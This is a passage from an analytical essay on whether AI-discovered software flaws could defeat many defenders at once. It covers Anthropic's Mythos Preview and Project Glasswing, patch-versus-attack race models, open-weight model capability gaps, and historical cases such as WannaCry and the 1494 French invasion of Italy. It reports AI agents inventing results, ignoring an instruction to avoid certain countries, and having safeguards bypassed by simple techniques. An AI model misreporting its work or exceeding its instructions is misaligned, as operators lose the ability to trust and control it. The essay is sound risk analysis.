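These were laboratory demonstrations, and Anthropic reported every flaw to the makers before publishing. Outsiders can confirm the repairs, and Apple and Google credit Anthropic and its model for some of them. But The Hacker News points out that outsiders can't check how much of each attack the model built on its own. Anthropic mentions "little human involvement" without saying what people did at each stage.

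The October attacks are bad news for anyone who relies on a mixture of brands. One model broke five widely used products from different makers, including Chrome and Safari, which experts have studied for many years. Google has also repaired 62 serious Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported, 13 of which allowed an escape from the sandbox. When products have that many flaws, using different ones gives little protection, as Chen and colleagues found in their simulations.

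But the model still had to build five separate attacks, none of which would work on all five products. An attacker with the Android method would have to steal phones one at a time, and the Linux method reaches only servers that use the feature. A hospital that had switched off the feature would have been safe from that method, whoever supplied its servers. An organisation's protection from this kind of attacker therefore seems to depend more on what it exposes to strangers than on which brands it buys.

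Schneier and Lie also point out that language models work best on software like their training data, such as popular browsers and well-known open-source projects. They are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks. An ordinary attacker with a good model may therefore find unusual software harder to break, but one with specialist knowledge could make up the difference, and the makers of such software were not the first to get the model. One reader commented below the essay that such software is typically so insecure that nobody needs a leading AI to break it.

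The finding that most resembles a common cause failure got less attention. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity to devices that use wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of them. An attacker could have set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. The developers have since repaired the flaw. It was a programming error, but it would have affected devices that shared the library, whoever made them, in much the same way as a weakness in the mathematics of encryption.

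### What defenders did with their head start

A head start is the period in which defenders can use a new capability before attackers have it. Anthropic tried to create one through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations while withholding it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners, and about 50 organisations had access in the first weeks. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A few hundred organisations could therefore protect a large part of the world's defenders by repairing their own products,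 because so many defenders rely on the same ones.

By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This supports the worry that software cleaned up with one generation of models will still have weaknesses that the next generation finds. The result for curl is evidence against this. Firefox is a far larger program, with more places where flaws could go unnoticed, so each result may be typical of similar programs.

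Repair was much slower than discovery, particularly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than a thousand projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. By 22 May the company had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%. At the April launch, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of everything the model had found, but that figure is not comparable with the 14%, which counts only reported flaws. If the true number of serious flaws is about 3,900, as Anthropic projected from its checks, the 75 repairs are about 2% of the total.

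Part of the delay was deliberate, because the industry's convention allows 90 days for repairs before anyone publishes a flaw, and many reports were only weeks old. But several maintainers said they had no capacity left, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they could design repairs. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. Companies repairing their own code were faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Anthropic model.

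AI can also speed up repair, but it repairs flaws less reliably than it finds them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six complex, high-impact flaws, under varying instructions. The models rarely produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program working as before. Often they closed only some of the ways to reach the flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample is small and unrepresentative, so the result is better evidence about hard repairs than routine ones, but hard repairs are the ones that hold up volunteers.

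Microsoft had far more staff than any volunteer project and still fell behind. ProPublica saw a recording of an internal meeting in mid-May, at which a manager confirmed that the model had performed as Anthropic had claimed. In April it had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, a program that businesses and governments use to manage documents. It had also found hundreds of serious flaws in other popular products, most of them still unrepaired. Managers expected the SharePoint team to spend months fixing the critical flaws first, then the important ones in August, and then about 300 of moderate severity.

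Defenders ordinarily fix moderate flaws last, which may be a mistake against this kind of attacker. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, told ProPublica that an attacker can combine four minor flaws into one severe one. Microsoft replied that its assessments had long accounted for such combinations. It would not say how many flaws it had repaired since the meeting.

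Microsoft's public updates show at least that repairs continued. On 14 July, Krebs on Security (2026) counted at least 570 repairs in that month's update, almost triple the previous monthly record. ProPublica puts the figure above 600. Microsoft attributed the growth to flaws found with the help of AI, and not only Anthropic's. The Record reported that Microsoft's own system had found 16 of the flaws in one monthly update, four of them critical. In October, when Anthropic reorganised Glasswing into three levels of access, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* still described repair as the bottleneck.

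A supplier's repair doesn't protect customers until they install it. According to figures from the telecommunications company Verizon, cited by TechInformed, the median time organisations took to fully resolve a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. AI may not have caused the rise, but it means customers were slowing down while suppliers were sending them more repairs.

### What attackers are known to have done

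Attackers did use AI during these months. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are weaker than Mythos. Anthropic thought commentators paid too much attention to AI-written exploits. It considered it more dangerous that AI let attackers work faster and against more targets at every stage of an attack, with fewer people.

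ProPublica reports that some hackers have automated attacks with AI and appear to be using technology similar to Mythos Preview to find and exploit weaknesses, but that it is unclear whether any of them exploited a specific flaw that the model had found. Attackers were already using two of the flaws fixed in Microsoft's July update when it came out, but this happened regularly before AI, so it is weak evidence of anything new.

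The best statistics come from the security company VulnCheck. In the first half of 2026, it found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws, equivalent to about 1.4% of those published in the period. Of the 1,061 flaws it identified as discovered with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be between about 0.7% and 2.2%. Flaws found with AI were therefore not much more likely than others to be exploited, at least by the middle of the year.

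AI is increasing the number of flaws that people find, so an equal rate of exploitation can still mean more exploited flaws. If the number published doubled and attackers still exploited 1.4% of them, they would exploit twice as many. The figures also leave out any flaw that attackers discovered with AI and kept secret.

Publishing a patch can help attackers, who may work out from the change what was wrong. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also used 21 Windows kernel patches to produce 8 attacks that gave a user with few privileges complete control of the machine. The researchers noted that attackers must still choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and money.

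### The November outages

For a week in November 2026, it seemed to many people that a general failure had begun. On 11 November, a fault at Microsoft disrupted email and other office services around the world. On 13 November, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and the next day Apple, Marriott and an internal network at the NSA had trouble.

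The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started to install over the summer, and said AI did not cause the outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. These explanations are all different, and none involves an attacker. Unrelated faults sometimes happen close together, and once several had made headlines, reporters had a reason to cover Marriott's sign-in problems that they would not have had a month earlier.

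There may be an indirect connection with AI. In October, after AI had helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, the authorities urged everyone to install fixes quickly. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up as expected after this work. The company Calif then announced that it had found a flaw in Java with AI's help, and on 17 November the US cybersecurity agency told organisations to install the fix for that too.

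Many systems depend on PHP and Java, as they do on the Log4j library, so a hurried repair to either can itself be a common cause of failure. The evidence for this is one official's account of one agency and a report by Grantham-Philips and colleagues of some limited outages elsewhere. It doesn't cover the grounded flights or the Microsoft fault.

Later in the month, an anonymous source told the Associated Press that attackers had broken into an unclassified CIA system for collecting publicly available information. This was a real cyberattack, but nobody has said publicly who was responsible. Both sides expect local failures like this intrusion into a single unclassified system in an ordinary year.

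### Why no general collapse followed

The argument that a jump will defeat everyone applies only if attackers have the new ability and use it widely. They are not known to have done so with the strongest models in 2026, so the absence of a collapse does not refute the argument. It also does little to support the opposing argument, that differences between defenders would contain the damage, because no known mass attack with such a model has tested those differences.

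The spring is the easiest period to interpret. Most of the serious flaws were still open in mid-May, at Microsoft as well as in the volunteer projects, so repairs cannot be what kept defenders safe then. Either attackers did not know about those flaws, or they knew and did not use them. Holding back Mythos Preview would explain attackers not knowing. It probably helped keep the weeks after April quiet, because an attacker with the model would have found thousands of unrepaired weaknesses and been able to exploit them cheaply.

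Restricted access is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Epoch AI's review suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and some were open to anyone who paid, but no wave of attacks followed. Writing exploits was still hard before April, and criminals have limited staff and limited uses for a break-in. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this, since attackers leave nearly 99% of published flaws alone. The threshold model's assumption that attackers try every defender is too pessimistic here.

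From June the explanations become difficult to separate. On 9 June Anthropic announced the general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Microsoft's managers had treated 31 May as the date by which the rest of the world would have caught up, but it passed without a visible surge. The safeguards may have worked, the repairs may have arrived in time, or attackers may have been slow to change their habits. Any of these would explain the low rate of exploitation that VulnCheck found. Telling them apart would require data on individual flaws, showing when the supplier issued a repair, when each victim installed it and when an attacker first tried to use the flaw. Many failed attempts against repaired systems would favour repair as the explanation, while very few attempts of any kind would favour restricted access or attackers'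 limits.

In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. On that forecast, the more severe test would begin in about December 2026, and it would become harsher if such abilities spread to models that anyone can download.

Eight months without a mass attack could be luck. If the chance of a mass attack were 20% a year with attackers' abilities at their 2026 level, eight months would pass without one about 86% of the time. If the chance were 50% a year, that would still happen 63% of the time. Someone who at first thought these two annual chances equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about 58 to 42. This calculation assumes the danger was constant, but the danger probably grew as more people gained access, which makes the quiet early months even less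 informative.

Many defenders may also have failed already without knowing it. Criminals who lock up a hospital's records have to announce themselves to get paid, so the lack of reports of mass extortion or destruction is good evidence that it did not happen. An intelligence service that copies documents has reason to stay hidden, so a lack of reports is much weaker evidence that mass spying did not happen. ProPublica's sources at Microsoft knew that hackers had obtained parts of the company's source code over the years, and having that code would make it easier to search for flaws in secret.

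Defenders can investigate this possibility better than they can investigate luck. Each repair identifies a weakness that had existed for years, and organisations that kept detailed logs can search them for signs that someone exploited it before anyone reported it. If these searches showed that attackers had exploited the same flaw at many organisations months earlier, then a common cause failure happened in 2026 without anyone noticing. Organisations that delete their logs after a few weeks cannot check.

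## How much time do defenders have before a new ability is used against everyone?

A capability jump defeats every defender only if attackers use the new ability widely before the defenders adjust. Each defender's exposure window is the time between an attacker gaining the ability and the defender gaining protection against it. An attacker who arrives after the window closes has to find a different method of attack.

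### A race between attack and repair

Suppose attackers have a method that works against every defender who has not installed a certain repair. They reach each unprotected defender at a rate of h per day, and each unprotected defender installs the repair at a rate of m per day. If both rates stay constant, an attack takes 1/h days on average to arrive and a repair takes 1/m days. Attacks and repairs remove defenders from the unprotected group in the proportion h to m, so the share that attackers eventually hit is

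h / (h + m)

If defenders take 14 days on average to repair a flaw, an attack that takes an average of 140 days to reach each defender hits 9% of them before they repair it. An attack that takes an average of one day hits 93%, even though the flaw is the same and the defenders are just as diligent.

A head start helps because some defenders finish their repairs before the attacks begin. After a head start of T days, a fraction e^(−mT) of defenders is still unprotected. A 28-day head start is twice the average repair time, so it leaves 13.5% unprotected. The one-day attack hits 93% of those, which reduces the share of all defenders hit from 93% to about 13%. If attackers instead have a week before any repair exists, the one-day attack reaches 99.9% of defenders in that week, and the 140-day attack reaches 5%.

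Once attacks are much faster than repairs, even faster attacks make little difference. Cutting the average from one day to one minute would raise the 13% only to 13.5%. The outcome then depends mostly on how many defenders are still unprotected when the attack begins.

The model treats one flaw at a time, but a jump like the one in April 2026 exposes many. If ten flaws appear together, each with the same 13% risk, and the ten races are independent, 74% of defenders lose at least one race. In practice the outcomes are correlated, because an organisation that installs one update promptly usually installs the others promptly too, and a single update often repairs several flaws. The true figure would therefore lie between 13% and 74%.

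An average of 14 days is also optimistic. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. If defenders patch at a steady rate, that median implies an average of about 126 days, and a 28-day head start would leave 80% of them unprotected. Limiting the one-day attack to 13% of defenders would require a head start of about eight and a half months.

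Changing an encryption method takes even longer. If organisations took five years on average, 82% of them would still be using the old method after a year's head start.

### Slammer and WannaCry

Slammer, one of the worms Geer and colleagues cited in their warning about software monoculture, began spreading on 25 January 2003. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (David Moore and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 computers. It carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic overloaded networks, which put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights.

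Microsoft had published a patch six months before the Slammer worm spread. If every organisation had patched at a steady rate, taking 14 days on average, about two machines in a million would still have been unprotected after six months. The real number was far higher because some organisations install patches within days and others never do. Many also did not know they had the database software that Slammer attacked, because it came inside other products. Nobody could have caught up in the ten minutes the worm took to spread.

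The WannaCry worm, which began spreading on 12 May 2017, locked the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom. Within about two days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) puts the worldwide losses at more than $4 billion. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, and the method of attack had been public for about one month. The damage would have been worse if Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher with no connection to the victims, had not found a way to stop the worm within hours.

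A worm spreads faster as it infects more machines, because each infected machine attacks others. The constant rate h therefore describes a person working through a list of targets better than it describes Slammer. Isolating the machines beforehand would have saved most of them, so these outbreaks count as cascades by the rough test given earlier. But they could spread this way only because so many machines shared one unpatched flaw.

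### What slows attackers down

A worm needs no supervision once released, but most other attacks have needed skilled people at many steps. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of these people, more than a shortage of weak targets, limited the number of attacks. They cite Ablon and Bogart's 2017 finding that turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average.

AI agents have weakened this limit most. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI system did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and that the operators had to check the AI's work by hand because the AI exaggerated and invented results.

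Less than a year later, a single operator got much further with a few hundred agents. The agents used a cheap open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can run it without supervision. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes the attack, drawing on a count by the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August, the agents began work on two flaws in a print-management program, four days after the flaws became public, and broke into a first victim in under four hours. When the main campaign started the next morning, they broke into eleven organisations in 26 seconds. In total, they broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, across 48 countries. If the program's users made repairs at the pace Moody's found, about 96% of them would still have been unprotected that morning.

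Attackers also risk losing a method when they use it widely, because victims and security companies can study the attack, find the flaw and publish a fix. An attacker with only one method therefore has reason to save it for a few valuable targets. The NSA kept the flaw behind WannaCry secret for years and warned Microsoft only after hackers had leaked the method. Attackers have less reason to hold back when a replacement costs a few thousand dollars of computing. They have almost none when they have broken an encryption method, because they can read recorded messages without touching the victim's computers.

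Another limit is the difficulty of making money from every victim. WannaCry's victims paid a total of about $250,000, roughly a dollar for each infected computer, though the attackers' motive is still unclear. Suppose an attack on a small clinic brings in $20,000 one time in fifty, or $400 on average. No gang would spend $2,000 of skilled labour on it, but many would spend $50 on agents. Agents can also sort stolen files and write the demands. They help less with moving the money past banks and police, so they probably ease this limit less than they ease the shortage of skill. The limit doesn't apply to attackers who only want to cause damage.

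Attackers' fear of arrest may weaken too. Investigators often recognise attackers by the tools they reuse and the hours they work, and Murphy and Stone expect AI agents to leave fewer such clues. But operators can also find agents hard to control. The agents in the print-management campaign ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

It is unclear how much attackers' habits had changed by the autumn of 2026. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase in the use of zero-days by mid-September and guessed that attackers could still find enough targets with years-old flaws. Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Then details of the October flaws in PHP leaked early, and Amazon's decoy servers recorded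 attempts to exploit them 12 hours before defenders had a fix to install.

### How a new ability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why attackers can expect to obtain a capable model eventually. As chips become cheaper and training methods need less computation, the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling, and more organisations can afford it. The same savings let the richest developers reach new levels first, so dangerous abilities tend to appear at a few large companies and spread later. If the cost fell by two thirds each year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $110 million two years later. An open-weight release shortens the wait, because everyone else then pays only to run the model.

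Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to strengthen defences, because preventing the spread altogether would require intrusive control.

An adaptation buffer gives a head start only to defenders who can use the new ability during that time, as the members of Project Glasswing could. Most organisations could not. Governments can also take access away. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, in June 2026 the United States required licences before foreigners could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and government users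 in allied countries.

Several groups have tried to measure the length of this buffer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks and a model released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as a closed model released four months earlier. These comparisons came too soon to show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April.

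Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its parameters. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% on a test of writing exploits for 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

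The joint assessment also included a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no staff watching for intruders and was deliberately built with a route to the end, so the result applies to small, weakly defended companies. The American models ran with their safeguards off, so their results show more capability than an ordinary customer could get from them.

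Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap in exploit-writing. The company announced it on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), delayed publishing the parameters for two weeks while selected security partners had access. After two weeks, 37% of defenders would still be unprotected if repairs took 14 days on average, and 89% would be at the pace Moody's found.

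In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that models as capable as Mythos Preview had already arrived, sooner than Anthropic had forecast in June. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and has an interest in its own models comparing well, but CAISI separately rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

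An independent experiment supports the claim about exploits. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet sent to users. After the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation, the model produced a working attack on each of six successive releases in 12 to 48 hours, for about $1,000 each. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user opened a web page. The same approach failed on Chrome at a similar total cost.

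When a project publishes a repair before its users can install it, attackers with a cheap model can use the repair to find the flaw before anyone is protected. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers weekly, and Ament and colleagues think that may not be fast enough. Attackers may not even need a published repair. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public repair existed. Volunteer projects that discuss flaws among themselves before releasing a repair may therefore have to tell fewer people.

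The latest estimate of the gap comes from Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October. They found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. This is close to the upper end of AISI's July range, but the two groups used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened.

If every defender had that gap as a head start, about 21% of them would still be unprotected at the end of it at the pace Moody's found, or about 4% at the faster pace implied by Verizon's median of 43 days. Both figures assume that a fix for every flaw exists on the first day, which was far from true for the flaws Glasswing's partners found. They also assume that attackers have to wait for an open-weight model, but a rich state may build its own and a criminal may get past a closed model's safeguards.

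Developers can choose to give defenders more time. In October, Moonshot introduced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability before publishing the parameters (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It is uncertain how long such a reduction lasts, because anyone with the parameters can train the model further. AISI warns that people can often undo training that only teaches a model to refuse.

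AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no attack route deliberately built in. The two closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke through in every completed run. If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, people could download a model with that ability by about the middle of 2027.

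Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's parameters in April, because little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's release. After a run of serious flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this view, though nervously, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He points out that finding an exploit is only one step. An attacker using the Firefox method, for instance, still has to get people to visit a malicious page. This is a good reason to expect h to be lower than the exploit tests alone suggest, though the print-management campaign shows how quickly agents can complete the other steps when victims' servers are open to the internet.

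### Organisations that repair slowly

Any average hides the organisations that most need a long head start, which Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organisations. They run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. A UK government survey found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many of the rest have taken a reasonable risk, because most of them were never worth an attacker's time. A year without an attack then seems to justify spending no more the next year.

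Suppose four fifths of defenders take 7 days on average to repair a flaw and the other fifth take 180 days. The overall average is about 42 days. If everyone worked at that average pace, a 180-day head start would leave 1.3% of defenders unprotected. In the mixed group it leaves 7.4% unprotected, and nearly all of them are slow defenders. If the slow fifth are mostly schools or rural hospitals, one attack could disable more than a third of a service even though only 7.4% of defenders nationally are unprotected.

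An organisation that repairs most of its machines quickly can also be breached through one that it misses. In March 2017 the US government warned the credit-reporting company Equifax about a serious flaw in software it used. Staff installed the repair within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans, and the company took 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended that Equifax keep an accurate inventory of its computers.

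Murphy and Stone conclude that slow organisations will have to do better than today's leading defenders, because attackers will arrive sooner. The Firefox experiment supports this, since a two-week policy is too slow against an exploit that takes two days to build. Murphy and Stone wrote before the jump of 2026, and the surge in attacks they predicted had not clearly arrived by that autumn. However, the number of schools among the 395 victims fits their account of who would suffer first.

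A small hospital is unlikely to install repairs faster by hiring, since other employers compete for the same scarce specialists. It can move its records to a large supplier that installs repairs centrally within days, as companies that rent computers from Google or Microsoft already do for part of their systems. But it would then share that supplier, and any flaw the supplier missed, with many of the hospitals that are supposed to take in its patients in an emergency.

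## How often has one advance overturned many defences at once?

A jump defeats nearly everyone only if it is large compared with how much defences vary in strength, and nobody has kept historical records of that variation. Researchers have instead measured how often a technology suddenly moves far ahead of its past trend, which is easier. This gives a rough idea of how common big jumps are, but only particular cases show how they affect defenders. Two of the best known are the guns that the French brought into Italy in 1494 and the diseases that reached the Americas after 1492.

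### Sudden advances in 37 technologies

Between about 2015 and 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for past cases of abrupt technological progress. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering rewards for examples and searching online for graphs with sharp rises. It then looked for measurements related to these suggestions that had usable historical data, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day.

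The researchers measured each advance by how many years it was ahead of the previous trend. For example, if a measurement had been rising by 2 units a year and an invention took it from 600 to 800 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. They classed discontinuities of more than ten years as moderate and those of more than a hundred as large. Some trends were too erratic to predict meaningfully, so a researcher also judged whether each advance clearly broke with an established trend. They called advances that did "robust".

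Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events in 37 trends produced large, robust discontinuities. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Another five caused moderate, robust discontinuities. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but some records are very long, so the average rate was only about one per trend per thousand years.

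Even that rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the group searched for trends that contained jumps. Grace treats the one-third figure as an upper bound at best, and describes much of the data as somewhat unreliable. But an attacker's ability may depend on many technologies. If it depended on ten, each jumping at this rate, a large jump in at least one of them would occur about once a century, which is the rate in the earlier worked example.

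Few of the ten events overturned anyone's defences, and only two, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile, clearly weakened many separate defenders at once. Germany's Paris Gun, from the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells were small and too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. An air defence that shot down nine bombers in ten, which would have been excellent against ordinary bombs, would have been nearly useless against nuclear ones. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the time needed to strike New York from Moscow from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, and no city could stop one.

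How far an advance is ahead of the trend is also a poor guide to its effect on defenders. By one of Grace's calculations, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, yet it mainly harmed its owners, who ran it at a loss. Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead was far short of the study's ten-year minimum, but it was enough to threaten products from many unconnected makers.

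### Do attack and defence stay in balance?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, thinks that new technology rarely upsets the balance between attack and defence for long. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither died out nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold with no visible rise in biological attacks. The rate of death in war varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords to airstrikes. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker also has something to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own.

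Tabarrok also argues that the damage a new weapon could do is only an upper limit on what it will cost defenders, because they will buy any protection that costs less. People who predicted that scarce oil would ruin the economy missed a similar limit, because they projected rising prices but left out the substitutes that high prices would encourage. If oil doubles to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker that can use vegetable oil for $150 pays $150. Accurate rifles let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometre away, and the US Secret Service responded with an armoured car and bulletproof glass. If cheap drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for almost any countermeasure that cost less than the ship.

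The war figures are weak evidence for the first argument. Deaths in a war depend heavily on how much a country will suffer before it gives up, and the First World War was one of the deadliest periods on record even though its defences were famously strong. A flat trend over six centuries can also hide a decade in which one region's defences collapsed. A recovery fifty years later doesn't help the people who lived there at the time, and the societies that suffered most may have left no statistics.

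Cybercrime figures can understate a shift towards attack, because people avoid putting valuable things where they can't protect them. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, shifted the balance strongly towards defence, and people responded by moving their banking and shopping online. A large shift towards attack could cause people to stop doing some business online, and a count of thefts wouldn't include that loss.

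An essay from The Course Correct argues against treating the balance between attack and defence as a single quantity. It defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, which depends on who is fighting and what they want. An invader might have to spend three times as much as the defender to seize half a country, but only as much as the defender to seize all of it, because the defender's forces would be spread too thinly. An average over all conflicts is therefore little help to a hospital estimating its chances against a particular gang.

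The argument about money is stronger, and it explains why many alarming forecasts fail. But it holds only if effective protection exists and the people at risk can afford it and have time to install it.

### French guns in Italy

In September 1494 Charles VIII of France led an army into Italy to claim the kingdom of Naples. Italy was divided among many states and cities, each with its own walls. Most of those walls were tall and fairly thin, built mainly to keep out men with ladders. The Italians had cannon, but many were heavy and slow to fire. The French had lighter bronze guns on horse-drawn carriages, and their crews could quickly start firing iron balls at the base of a wall.

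Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine historian who lived through the Italian Wars, wrote that the French guns did in hours what had previously taken days in Italy. In February 1495 the fortress of Monte San Giovanni, said to have once withstood a seven-year siege, fell in about eight hours. Charles VIII of France entered the city of Naples later that month. Having many separate walls, spread far apart, had helped little because nearly all of them were vulnerable to the same guns.

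The guns don't fully explain the French success. Milan's ruler had encouraged the invasion. Florence's ruler handed over several fortresses soon after the French stormed the small town of Fivizzano and killed its garrison, so most of those fortresses never faced the guns. Two castles in Naples held out for weeks. Some historians therefore think that fear and politics mattered more than artillery. Many of the defenders did fail together, but partly because they saw what had happened to the first.

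Italian states recovered politically within months. Venice, Milan, the pope and Spain formed an alliance in March 1495, Charles went home that year, and the French soon lost Naples. Developing a new kind of defence took longer. When French and Florentine guns broke through Pisa's wall in 1500, the attackers found a ditch and a bank of earth behind it, and their assault failed. Earth absorbed cannon balls that would have shattered stone. Over the next few decades, engineers across Italy built low, thick walls backed with earth, with projecting corners from which guns could cover the ground in front, and sieges became long again. A few such designs had existed before 1494.

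Defenders paid to restore the balance and it returned, largely as Tabarrok's arguments predict. But the new walls were very expensive. Siena spent so much on them in the 1550s that it had little left for an army to relieve the city, and in 1555 it surrendered after a long siege and lost its independence. Large states could afford the walls more easily than small ones, so the recovery left power concentrated in fewer states.

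The French guns had also improved gradually over several decades. Charles's grandfather had used artillery to help retake Normandy from the English in 1449 and 1450, when dozens of strongholds fell in about a year. Italian rulers had more than forty years to notice, but most kept their old walls.

### Epidemics in the Americas

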